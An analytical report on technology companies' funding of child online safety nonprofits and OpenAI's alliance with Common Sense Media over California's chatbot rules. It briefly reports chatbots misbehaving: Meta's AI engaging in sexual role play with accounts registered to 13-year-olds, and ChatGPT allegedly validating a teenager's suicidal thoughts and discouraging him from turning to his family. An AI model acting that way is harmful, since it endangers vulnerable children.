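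The newsletter writer firstfish notes in *The Fox is in the Hen House* that "digital wellness" took up 42 per cent of the PTA's spending on programmes and services in 2024, far more than any other subject. This suggests that the PTA would find technology companies' sponsorship hard to replace, though it doesn't show how much of the money came from them.

### ConnectSafely and PROJECT ROCKIT

ConnectSafely has supported several of Meta's products for young people. In 2017, when Meta launched Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, ConnectSafely's chief executive, Larry Magid, called it "training wheels for social media and messaging". More than 100 public health advocates opposed the app, and Magid defended it in an article. His argument was reasonable if the app's parental supervision worked, since a child who is going to send messages anyway may be safer when parents supervise.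 The US Federal Trade Commission later accused Meta of misleading parents about their control over whom their children could talk to. Meta is contesting the agency's proposed restrictions.

In 2023 Meta opened Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality social network, to teenagers aged 13 to 17. The company said that ConnectSafely and other groups had contributed to the safety features, and ConnectSafely wrote a guide for parents. If ConnectSafely did improve the features, its work went beyond advising parents and also helped families who never read the guide.

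ConnectSafely also wrote a parents' guide to Meta's AI chatbot, which Meta rolled out across its platforms in April 2024. In the guide, the group says Meta has guidelines that "tell a generative AI model what it can and cannot produce". In tests that began in January 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* found that the chatbot would engage in sexual role play with accounts registered to children as young as 13. Meta called the tests manipulative but later restricted such role play for minors. The statement in the guide may have been accurate, since guidelines can permit too much, but it would have reassured parents more than it should have. An unfunded group could have made the same mistake by relying on Meta's description without trying the chatbot.

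Meta has supported PROJECT ROCKIT, an Australian anti-bullying group, for more than a decade. In 2022 Meta promised it new money to consult young Australians about the metaverse, the company's term for its virtual worlds. The group paid hand-picked consultants aged 18 to 25 for interviews and praised Meta's "commitment to co-designing the metaverse responsibly" in its report. A year later, the group published an upbeat safety guide to Meta's Horizon Worlds.

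PROJECT ROCKIT's chief executive, Lucy Thomas, also gave a favourable quote for the Teen Accounts announcement. Two months later Australia passed a law banning children under 16 from social media, and Thomas said on television that many people feared the ban would make life online less safe for young people. She did not mention during the interview that Meta funds her group.

### The TikTok messages

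In February 2026 the Tech Oversight Project published *Unsealed Court Documents Expose Big Tech's P.R. Strategy Behind 'Safer Internet Day'*, which includes extracts from messages that TikTok employees wrote in 2019 and 2020. One employee wrote of the National PTA, "They'll also do whatever we want", and added that its chief executive would "do press statements for us". Another called Magid "a good shield for us going forward".

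Most of this was already public, because the school districts' lawyers had quoted the same messages in November 2025 and Politico had reported some of them in December. The lawyers quoted slightly more of the remark about the PTA, which reads "do whatever we want going forward in the fall". With the extra words, it sounds more like a list of what TikTok's sponsorship would buy that autumn than a boast about controlling the PTA. Both versions leave out part of the message, so this reading is only a guess.

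The messages show that at least some TikTok employees expected publicity and protection from critics in return for the company's money. They don't show that the PTA had agreed to do whatever TikTok wanted, or that anyone there knew what the employee had written. They are also weak evidence about Magid, who had defended another company's product two years earlier. TikTok may have chosen him because he already held sympathetic views. However, Meta was supporting his organisation by then, so the industry may have influenced those views too.

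The contracts are better evidence about the PTA's conduct because the PTA agreed to them. According to the school districts' brief, TikTok's sponsorship agreements required the PTA to list the company on its website and provide "positive quotes" about the sponsorship. TikTok employees edited the PTA's quotes and gave it talking points for local leaders. The PTA also agreed not to give interviews "without first having a planning session" with TikTok's media team.

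Some of this is ordinary. Partners often edit each other's quotes for a joint announcement, and a promise to say something nice about a sponsorship does not require praising the app. The condition on interviews is more worrying because it gave TikTok a chance to influence what the PTA said to journalists, which is close to the opposite of what an independence clause does. The lawyers do not make clear whether the condition covered every interview or only those about joint events.

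TikTok also used the partnership for political purposes. It looked for event sites in "sensitive political districts", and according to one document, "Tampa gets us both Senators Rubio and Scott". The PTA published opinion articles supporting Family Pairing, TikTok's tool for parental supervision, which the company described as "of enormous value". TikTok also paid ConnectSafely to write a parents' guide to the app, and its chief executive, Shou Chew, cited that partnership in Senate testimony.

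At one of the joint events, held at a Los Angeles school in February 2020, a panel made up mostly of children under 13 talked about lying about their age to get social media accounts. TikTok employees wrote that they had "seriously dodged a bullet" when CBS and ABC cancelled plans to cover it. According to the Tech Oversight Project's summary of the exhibit, the Family Online Safety Institute was also involved. The messages are damaging to TikTok, which had heard directly from under-age users, but they don't show what either nonprofit did with the same information.

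As with the tobacco documents, plaintiffs' lawyers selected these extracts, and some of the sums and contract terms are redacted. The PTA is not a defendant, so it has had less reason to produce documents that support its side. The plaintiffs filed another batch of partly unsealed TikTok exhibits on 30 March 2026, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The PTA's own emails and the drafts of its quotes would reveal much more about whether it ever refused a request.

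### The replies and the evidence in the groups' favour

The National PTA told CNBC (2025) that it accepted Meta's sponsorship to have a "seat at the table" and that it does not endorse any social media platform. It also told the Tech Transparency Project that families who let teenagers use an app need to know how to use it safely. That second point is sound and would justify a parents' guide regardless of who paid for it. It is harder to see why the PTA needed Meta's sponsorship to have its views heard, and praising Meta for launching a product is close to an endorsement.

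But the PTA's lobbying did not simply follow its sponsors' wishes. In March 2025 ParentsSOS, a group of families who have lost children to online harms, wrote to complain about the PTA's partnerships with them. The parents objected that the companies had lobbied against online safety legislation that the PTA supported, according to a Politico article reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *Meta and TikTok Are Co-Opting Parents to Cover-Up Lies* (2025). This is strong evidence that the money did not buy the PTA's position on the legislation. The companies may still have gained from the partnership, because parents see a friendly quote about Instagram more often than a list of the bills that the PTA supports.

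Meta replies that the groups disclose its support on their websites and that it lists the partnerships on its own. These disclosures give some help to a journalist who looks for them, but much less to a parent reading an announcement. The table shows how disclosure varied on seven occasions described in the Tech Transparency Project's 2025 report and its August 2026 study of Meta's activity abroad, *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws*.

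| Occasion | Endorsement or reference | Disclosure of Meta's money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger Kids launch, 2017 | ConnectSafely praised the app | Yes, Meta mentioned an honorarium |
| Submission on Australia's Online Safety Act | Meta cited its support for PROJECT ROCKIT | Yes, a $1 million donation |
| Court declaration in Utah, 2023 | Meta cited ConnectSafely's guide | No |
| Safety guide to Horizon Worlds, 2023 | PROJECT ROCKIT explained the product | Yes, "supported by Meta" |
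| Teen Accounts launch, September 2024 | The National PTA and PROJECT ROCKIT praised the accounts | No |
| Newspaper article, September 2024 | Netsafe's chief executive argued against a ban for under-16s | No |
| Television interview, November 2024 | PROJECT ROCKIT's chief executive criticised Australia's ban | No |

A critic of Meta selected these cases, so the proportions mean little. The cases do show that Meta and its partners could disclose the money when they wanted to. Meta cited it to the Australian government as proof of its generosity. The omissions matter most in the last three cases, where the audience had reason to think it was getting an independent opinion.

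Thomas said that PROJECT ROCKIT only enters partnerships that include its "mandatory independence clause". She did not disclose how much Meta had paid.

PROJECT ROCKIT has criticised Meta at least once, after Meta decided in January 2025 to end third-party fact-checking and reduce content moderation. PROJECT ROCKIT, ConnectSafely and other members of Meta's Safety Advisory Council said that the decision had "profound implications that warrant careful scrutiny". PROJECT ROCKIT added in its own statement that Meta had not consulted it, and that the lack of expert input set a "troubling precedent".

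The groups on Meta's council were criticising how the company ran its product, the subject that funded groups supposedly avoid. Doing this together was probably easier than doing it alone, and neither group was asking for a law that would bind Meta. Still, a group that would say anything to keep its funding would have stayed silent. The criticism also shows that council membership gave these groups little say over one of Meta's most important safety decisions that year, which weakens the argument for joining such a council to gain influence.

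### Why the National PTA stopped taking Meta's money

In February 2026 the National PTA told its members that it would not seek more funding from Meta, citing "heightened public scrutiny and legal cases" involving the company, according to Tech Transparency Project's *National PTA Cuts Ties with Meta* (2026).

The most prominent of those cases was a test case in Los Angeles on whether social media companies were liable for making their products addictive. TikTok settled in January (Tech Oversight Project, 2026), leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as the defendants. The trial ended in March with a $6 million verdict, the first in roughly 2,000 consolidated cases. Both companies plan to appeal.

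The PTA's letter came a month before the verdict, according to the dates in The Next Web's article, although the article says the verdict prompted the PTA to stop. The trial, which included evidence about Meta's research on teenagers' mental health, is a more plausible cause. The PTA had also been under pressure for almost a year from bereaved parents, the Tech Transparency Project and the press.

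The PTA cited Meta's reputation as its reason for ending the partnership. It did not say that Meta had interfered with its advice or that the advice had been wrong, and it kept its other technology sponsors. In Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Commend the National PTA's Decision to End Meta Partnership* (2026), ParentsSOS and another campaign group welcomed the decision and urged the PTA to also end its partnerships with Discord, Google and TikTok. Google was the other defendant in the Los Angeles trial, and TikTok's employees had written the most embarrassing messages about the PTA. It would have been odd for the PTA to drop only Meta if it had been acting on principle.

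There is no good evidence that the PTA's positions changed afterwards. In early March its members lobbied Congress for public schools, immigrant families and children's health and safety, according to National PTA's *Hundreds of PTA Advocates to Take Action for Public Schools* (2026). Those aims are too broad to show whether its views changed after the break. It had also supported online safety legislation while Meta was still paying it, so it may have had little to change on that subject. Its response to Meta's next product for teenagers would be a better test, although continuing sponsorship from Google and TikTok would make even that hard to interpret.

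### Netsafe and the campaign against age bans

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025. Platforms must enforce it and face fines if they fail, so it places an obligation on developers. But it also takes a decision away from teenagers and their parents, and a person could oppose it while supporting strict rules on how platforms are designed. Opposition to a ban is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a group has adopted its funder's views.

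Brent Carey, chief executive of the New Zealand online safety charity Netsafe, argued against a ban in the *New Zealand Herald* in September 2024 without mentioning Meta's funding of Netsafe. In February 2026 he spoke at "Instagram Safety Camp", a Meta promotional event in Auckland, and said of a ban that "silver bullets don't work". Meta was making much the same argument, recommending Teen Accounts and parental controls instead.

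In a *Herald* opinion piece, the political analyst Bryce Edwards wrote that most of Netsafe's money appeared to come from the government and that the size of Meta's contribution was unclear. He quoted the broadcaster Jesse Mulligan, who argued that the amount hardly matters because even a small donor may give more in future. Mulligan asked whether a chief executive would want to meet Meta's partnerships team just after calling for a ban on its products. This self-censorship argument is a good reason to disclose the funding, but it is weak evidence of what Carey actually thought, because it would apply equally to a director whose views had never changed.

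Edwards himself thought that Netsafe's case against a ban had "a lot of logic". Netsafe told the Tech Transparency Project that Meta had not commissioned or approved Carey's article. Netsafe also said that it does not regard Teen Accounts or parental controls as sufficient protection, and that platforms "must demonstrate that safety measures are effective in practice". That demand goes well beyond advice to parents, and Meta probably would not have chosen to promote it.

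Thomas similarly said that numerous academics and experts shared PROJECT ROCKIT's view of the Australian law. There are also reasons to doubt the law that are unrelated to Meta's funding. Think Global Health's *The Rise of Social Media Bans* says it is unclear whether bans will reverse the rise in mental health disorders among adolescents. Australia's online safety regulator reported in July 2026 that the number of children using the restricted platforms had fallen only slightly. The regulator blamed this mainly on the platforms' poor age checks, so supporters of the ban can cite the same finding to argue for stricter enforcement.

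Most of the people the Tech Transparency Project found promoting Teen Accounts were paid Instagram influencers. Many of them labelled their posts as advertising, at least with a hashtag, but Carey and Thomas gave their audiences no such disclosure. Meta says it has held more than 40 events around the world since 2024 to promote its safety tools.

Meta also supports nonprofits in several of these countries. ReachOut Australia, a youth mental health service, used Meta's money to make a series that heavily promotes Teen Accounts. ReachOut says no partner reviews or approves what it publishes. In Brussels, the nonprofit ThinkYoung runs networks of young people and parents that aim to advise European regulators. Meta appears to fund these networks entirely. The head of Spain's Fad Juventud, who belongs to the parents' network, told a ThinkYoung panel, "We don't believe in ban as the solution."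 Meta's general director for Spain and Portugal sits on Fad Juventud's board of trustees.

Meta told the project that it had "never directed a partner to advocate a particular point of view". That may be true even if Meta chose partners who already agreed with it. The project did not compare these groups with unfunded ones in the same countries, or examine their earlier views on age limits, from before Meta paid them. Its report shows that Meta has many allies abroad and that some did not disclose the relationship when they spoke.

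If Meta hoped to stop age limits, it has had little success. Bans have taken effect in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the United Arab Emirates has set a minimum age of 15. The French parliament passed a ban for younger teenagers, but the Constitutional Council blocked it because it infringed freedom of expression. Meta has fared better on exemptions. Brazil's new law exempts platforms with parent-supervised teen accounts from its age verification rule, and a Canadian bill would exempt platforms that meet certain safeguards. Meta's lobbying may have helped produce these exemptions, but the project does not show that any nonprofit played a part.

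### The Digital Childhood Alliance

Meta does not always fund the message that parents should manage the risk. In the United States, the company wants Apple and Google to check users' ages in their app stores. The bills it supports would also require the stores to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 could download an app.

The Digital Childhood Alliance campaigns for these bills. It began in February 2025 with more than 50 member groups, according to its *Over 50 Child Advocacy Groups Unite to Demand App Store Accountability* (2025). Its senior policy counsel, John Read, later told Maryland legislators in *Proponent Testimony on HB 1179* that it had over 170 member groups, which he described as committed to "holding Big Tech accountable".

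In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the Alliance, citing three people familiar with the funding. Insurance Journal carries the full article as *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). Neither Meta nor the Alliance directly answered Bloomberg's questions about the money, though Meta said the two had collaborated. Two months earlier, Louisiana senator John Morris had pressed the Alliance's executive director, Casey Stefanski, on whether technology companies were funding it, and she refused to answer, according to Privacy Daily's *Louisiana App Store Bill Draws Contentious Debate at Senate Markup* (2025). She did say that the Alliance was "happy" to have Meta's support for Louisiana's app store bill, Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025) reports.

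Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than a tax return, but an organisation that took no money from technology companies could easily have told the senator so. The amount and start date of Meta's funding remain unknown, and without the date nobody can tell whether any member group changed its position after Meta began to pay.

The Alliance asks for a legal duty on technology companies, so it does not fit the usual complaint about industry-funded groups. Most of that duty, however, would fall on Meta's rivals. A Google official told a Louisiana newspaper that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supports such bills because they shift responsibility to app stores and leave Instagram alone. Google has a similar interest in making this claim, since it runs one of the stores. Parents would also have to approve each download.

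This suggests a broader version of the critics' claim: companies fund messages that place responsibility on anyone but themselves. Users are the most convenient group to hold responsible when the funding comes from the whole industry, as in a membership body like the Family Online Safety Institute. A company acting alone can shift responsibility to its competitors instead.

Children might benefit from this rivalry. Utah, Texas and Louisiana all passed app store laws in 2025, and at least eight states have imposed age-check requirements on social media platforms since 2024. Joel Thayer, a supporter of the app store bills, told Bloomberg that legislation fails when "big tech acts as a monolith". The companies are also paying to stop bills their rivals support. The App Association, which Apple backs, ran advertisements claiming that pornography companies were behind the app store proposals,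 but the adult industry's main lobby group said it was not pushing for them.

A federal court blocked the Texas law in December 2025. NetChoice (2026) cited that ruling in April when it urged Louisiana legislators to reject a nearly identical bill. Meta was still a member of NetChoice when Bloomberg reported that Meta was funding the Alliance, so it was supporting organisations on both sides.

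## OpenAI, Common Sense Media and California's rules on children and AI

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit best known for rating films, games and apps for parents. Its money comes from donations and from partnerships with technology and media companies, and it also campaigns for laws that would bind the companies it works with. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to write AI guidelines and educational material for families. In 2025 it sponsored a California bill on children's use of chatbots, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill.

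In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to campaign together for a ballot measure on the same subject. Critics said the measure was too weak and protected OpenAI more than children. Claims that a company has softened a nonprofit's position are usually hard to test, but the text of each proposal here is public, so anyone can compare them.

### The bill, the veto and the rival measures

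In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that proposes and lobbies for it. Common Sense sponsored AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have restricted companion chatbots. These are AI systems that simulate a lasting human relationship. The bill's findings cited lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers. One was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

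Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), it originally covered any AI system children were likely to use and would have created a public board to regulate those systems by level of risk. A later version replaced the board with bans on certain products, such as systems that assess a child's emotional state, and protected employees who reported violations. By September 2025 only the rules on companion chatbots remained. Common Sense and OpenAI were on opposite sides at the time, so a bill can be narrowed this much without its sponsor making a deal with a company.

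OpenAI and the main technology trade groups lobbied against even this version, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a ban on minors using these products. He promised to work on another bill the following year. He also signed SB 243, a narrower law by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

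That autumn, Common Sense tried to bypass the governor by proposing a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, that went further than the vetoed bill. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the measure included outright bans on some chatbot behaviour, four risk levels for AI products, compulsory safety audits and a right for harmed children to sue.

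In December OpenAI responded with a ballot measure that largely copied SB 243. CalMatters (2026) reported that under both proposals, the one with more "yes" votes would win. Critics called the move manipulative because voters who wanted to protect children could have ended up passing the weaker version. OpenAI could also afford a long campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that exempted them from an employment law.

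On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and said that it had written the new measure itself. However, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a law firm's submission to the state attorney general, presents the text as an amendment to an initiative already on file. The measure would have rewritten the chapter of law that SB 243 created, whereas AB 1064 would have added a new chapter. OpenAI's measure is therefore the more likely starting point, although this does not show who wrote any particular clause.

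### The texts compared

The table compares AB 1064 as the legislature passed it with the text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The last column shows AB 2023, one of two bills that legislators later built on the joint measure's framework. It reflects the bill as described in April in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026).

| Duty | AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | Joint measure (January 2026) | AB 2023 (April 2026) |
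|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up personal conversations | Most chatbots open to the public | Companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them |
| Age checks | From 2027, a reasonable decision that the user is not a child | Technology that estimates age; protective settings if age is unclear | Rules on age checks |
| Risk assessment | None | Yearly, for serious physical injury | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, among others |
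| Flattery | No chatbot that could foreseeably put validation above accuracy or safety | No specific rule | No excessively flattering responses |
| Time limits | None | Parents can set them | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly, full reports confidential | Yearly, reports confidential |
| Penalty per violation | $25,000 | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information | Up to $5,000, or $15,000 if intentional, for each child |
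| Families can sue under the new rules | Yes, including for punitive damages | No | Yes, including for punitive damages |

The joint measure would have covered more products than AB 1064. AB 1064 would have applied only to chatbots that met all three parts of its definition, so a company could have avoided it by removing one feature, such as unprompted questions about feelings. The joint measure would have covered most general chatbots, including ChatGPT.

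The age-check rules were also more specific, but they gave companies more protection when the software got a user's age wrong. A company had to treat the software's estimate as the user's real age unless it actually knew that an apparent adult was a minor, so a company whose software mistook a 14-year-old for an adult would probably still have complied. Under AB 1064, a family could have argued that the company's decision was unreasonable.

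The rules on emotional manipulation differed most. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, holding sexually explicit conversations and prioritising a child's engagement over safety. Developers can rarely rule out a particular reply in advance, so Newsom was probably right that this test would have kept many chatbots away from minors. Common Sense might not have seen that as a flaw, since it considers AI companions unsafe for anyone under 18.

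The joint measure required only "reasonable measures". Common Sense's announcement said the measure would stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, but the text restricted romantic role play only if the chatbot used sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with the child's real relationships. A chatbot that did none of these could apparently have simulated a romantic relationship with a 13-year-old.

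Companies had to prevent statements that would lead a child to believe the chatbot was human, "including" those that encouraged isolation from family or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. Another weakness of this wording was that a company could have argued that it did not cover a child who became dependent on a chatbot while knowing it was software.

The risk assessments had a similar gap. The measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Two groups that sponsor technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, objected in a letter to legislators that this definition ignored mental and emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

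The objection was mostly fair. A separate clause covered content that promoted eating disorders, dangerous stunts and graphic violence, but companies only had to do what was reasonable given the risks they had documented, and those were risks of physical injury.

Unlike AB 1064, the joint measure covered audits and advertising. It would have required companies to pay for an independent audit every year, with auditors using controlled accounts to test a chatbot's responses. It would also have barred companies from selling children's data without a parent's consent and from using children's activity across other websites to target advertisements at them.

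The full audit reports would have stayed secret, even from people who asked for them under public records law. The attorney general would have published short summaries and an annual report on industry trends. Researchers could have studied anonymised data but could not have identified the companies. Parents choosing between chatbots would therefore have learned much less than the state knew. Legislators kept the reports confidential in AB 2023, however, so confidentiality was not simply a nonprofit's concession to OpenAI.

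### Families' right to sue

The restrictions on lawsuits are the best evidence for the critics. Common Sense's original ballot measure and AB 1064 would both have let harmed children sue, but under the joint measure only the attorney general could enforce the new duties. The ordinary penalty also fell from $25,000 to no more than $1,000 per violation. A fine that small would matter to a company of OpenAI's size only if the state counted a very large number of violations.

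SB 243 already let injured people claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The measure kept this right for SB 243's own duties but did not extend it to the duties it added. It also barred claims under California's unfair competition law based on breaches of the added duties.

Children and parents could still seek damages individually under other state laws, so a lawsuit like the Raines' could probably have gone ahead. But the measure did not guarantee the same for class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Class actions matter when each child's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

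In March 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC said the measure limited families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write the rules on harms they had caused. In its letter, the coalition said that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. It also cited OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. The estimate doesn't measure how many users ChatGPT has harmed, but it does show that the chatbot's replies could affect many people who have such thoughts.

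EPIC's complaint about lawsuits was correct. CITED and Tech Oversight California overstated the measure's effect when they wrote that it would exempt AI companies from California's existing consumer laws, because individual claims for actual harm would still have been possible. The broader complaint that companies with OpenAI's record should not write the rules does not depend on the measure's details. Ireland's education department used a similar conflict-of-interest argument to keep the alcohol industry's lessons out of schools. But legislators routinely negotiate with the companies they regulate, and excluding those companies entirely would also exclude people who know how the products work.

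### Whether the alliance narrowed the measure

Common Sense's position changed between autumn 2025 and January 2026. It gave up the right to sue and, as CalMatters reported, dropped its proposals to ban smartphones in schools and to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The before-and-after comparison is clearer here than for the National PTA or ConnectSafely. The changes came just as Common Sense partnered with OpenAI, and most of them suited the company.

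But the comparison does not show that Common Sense changed its mind because OpenAI had paid it. OpenAI's main leverage was probably the rival measure and the campaign it could have funded. Even without any gift from OpenAI, Common Sense would have faced the same choice between a compromise and an expensive fight it might lose.

Common Sense Media also gained from the compromise. Three months after lobbying against AB 1064, OpenAI was publicly supporting age checks, independent audits and a ban on targeted advertising to children, all of which are obligations on developers. Under the measure, parents would have had to link their accounts to their children's and set time limits, but companies would have had to provide and promote those controls.

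Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was fairly open about the company's reasons. He told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, legislators and parents, and that building trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". Meta's staff reasoned similarly in private when they looked for a "public validator".

Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense, defended the deal as a way to avoid confusing voters with competing measures. He told KQED that he would use whatever strategy got protections into law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) quotes him calling the measure "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history". It may have been stronger than any law then in force, including SB 243, but its critics were comparing it with AB 1064 and with what they hoped to pass next.

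Steyer also said his polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of all parties. That makes the concessions harder to explain, because public support should have strengthened the group's bargaining position. But voters who support protecting children in general might well have voted for both measures, which would have made the result hard to predict.

John Bennett, CITED's director, thought Steyer had negotiated badly. He said campaigners usually start with an extremely strong proposal and bargain down in the legislature. He also objected that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been working with Bauer-Kahan. Steyer's allies might have insisted on keeping the right to sue, or there might have been no deal.

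Bennett was also worried that the measure would be hard to change. When California voters pass a law, legislators usually can't amend it without another public vote unless the law allows it. The joint measure allowed amendments that furthered its purposes if two thirds of each house agreed. The filed text changed only ordinary law, although CalMatters reported that it would amend the state constitution and Padilla criticised it on that basis. The measure would still be hard to change, though less so than a constitutional amendment, because a two-thirds majority is difficult to assemble against a well-funded industry. This matters because chatbots are changing quickly.

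### The coalition that OpenAI funded

On 1 April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that several child safety groups had joined a campaign, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, without knowing that OpenAI was behind it. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, writes that three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political committee on 8 January, the day the law firm filed the measure, and that OpenAI funded it entirely.

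The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. Gizmodo says it is unclear exactly how much went to the coalition.

In February the coalition emailed child safety groups to ask for their support. It described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in small print on an attached flyer, where the law required it. In March it sent emails asking groups to endorse general principles on AI and child safety, this time without naming OpenAI even in small print. The coalition's home page and membership page did not name OpenAI either.

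The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Two resigned after they learned of OpenAI's role, and another member first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. The leader of one nonprofit told the newspaper that it was "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering the company's involvement. Golin wanted parents, advocates and public health professionals to decide the rules.

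The February flyer named OpenAI, so Wilkins overstates the case in writing that the groups had no indication that the company had founded or funded the coalition. But the name was in small print on an attachment, which a reader could easily miss, particularly when the email itself named a trusted nonprofit as the sponsor. The emails were accurate about Common Sense but left out OpenAI's involvement, which mattered most to some recipients.

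OpenAI's lawyers had created the coalition, but an NBC Bay Area story described the company as "joining forces with" it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* relays that story. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, told the Standard that the coalition's website fit the classic definition of astroturfing, which means disguising a company's campaign as a grassroots movement.

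OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's questions. Common Sense had earlier told KQED that the measure would be the country's "strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law", whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not directly answer CITED's criticisms. The emails used Common Sense's name, but the published accounts do not show whether the group approved the wording.

The concealment is well documented, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's money changed anyone's views. The groups were not paid to change a position, and the Standard described the principles they endorsed in March as vague but fairly uncontroversial. Some of the groups may have agreed with every principle and objected only to the hidden backer. The concealment harmed legislators and the public, who could have taken a list of 14 organisations as independent support for OpenAI's campaign.

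Zukas and Gizmodo also suspect a commercial motive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a second company that sells identity checks. This argument seems weaker because no chatbot company would have needed Altman's product. The measure would have let companies estimate age with their own software or rely on signals from app stores and operating systems. Zukas was also writing for a company that sells VPNs, which some people use to avoid age checks.

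### Adam's Law

The joint measure never reached a vote. It needed 546,651 valid signatures to qualify for the November ballot, according to LAist, but by April the partners had paused it and turned to the legislature. Legislators were already considering two parallel bills that built on the measure's framework, AB 2023 in the Assembly and SB 1119 in the Senate.

The bills restored much of what the measure had left out. The April version of AB 2023 required companies to consider severe psychological harm and prevent excessive flattery, and it gave families back the right to sue. CITED supported AB 2023, though it had criticised the measure the bill was based on. This suggests it objected to the narrow definitions, the weak remedies and the private negotiation more than to the general design. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless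 legislators reduced its compliance burden. A group of child advocates at the University of San Diego thought the bill still did too little.

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 on 31 August. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) lists the requirements that the company strongly supported, including age checks, risk assessments, audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. All of these had been in the joint measure. The list omits time limits and families' right to sue.

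Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September as Adam's Law, in memory of Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law includes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against outputs including romantic role play, excessive flattery and messages that isolate users from their families. The final law is much closer to a "reasonable measures" standard than to AB 1064's ban on anything a chatbot might foreseeably do, but it covers more kinds of emotional harm than the joint measure clearly covered.

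*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes occasionally heated negotiations between OpenAI and the legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. The exemption is reasonable if Anthropic's age checks work, but teenagers often lie about their age, so an exempt company still needs good checks.

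The companies thus had considerable influence over the law without needing a nonprofit to speak for them. Their direct lobbying makes it hard to measure what OpenAI gained from its alliance with Common Sense. The alliance may even have helped the bill's supporters, because OpenAI had already publicly accepted audits and risk assessments and would have found it awkward to oppose them a few months later. Pressure from the Raine case, other lawsuits and Newsom's promise of a new bill could also explain the company's change of position.

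The change was large. In 2025 Lehane had supported the goal of a single national approach at a time when congressional Republicans wanted to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI supported a child safety law even though its president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws.

In May 2026 OpenAI also endorsed the federal Kids Online Safety Act. This is some evidence that OpenAI does not oppose every obligation on developers, but the bill is aimed mainly at social media, so most of its burden would fall on companies such as Meta and TikTok. In its post on SB 1119, OpenAI stressed that "AI is not social media" and praised the bill for preserving ChatGPT's memory feature. Its support for Adam's Law is better evidence of its intentions because that law applies directly to ChatGPT.

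### Common Sense as a tester of AI products

Common Sense also runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests how AI products behave with young people. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. Because the institute evaluates products, the risk is different from that of a sponsored parents' guide. Testers might go easy on a funder or avoid testing what the funder's products do badly.

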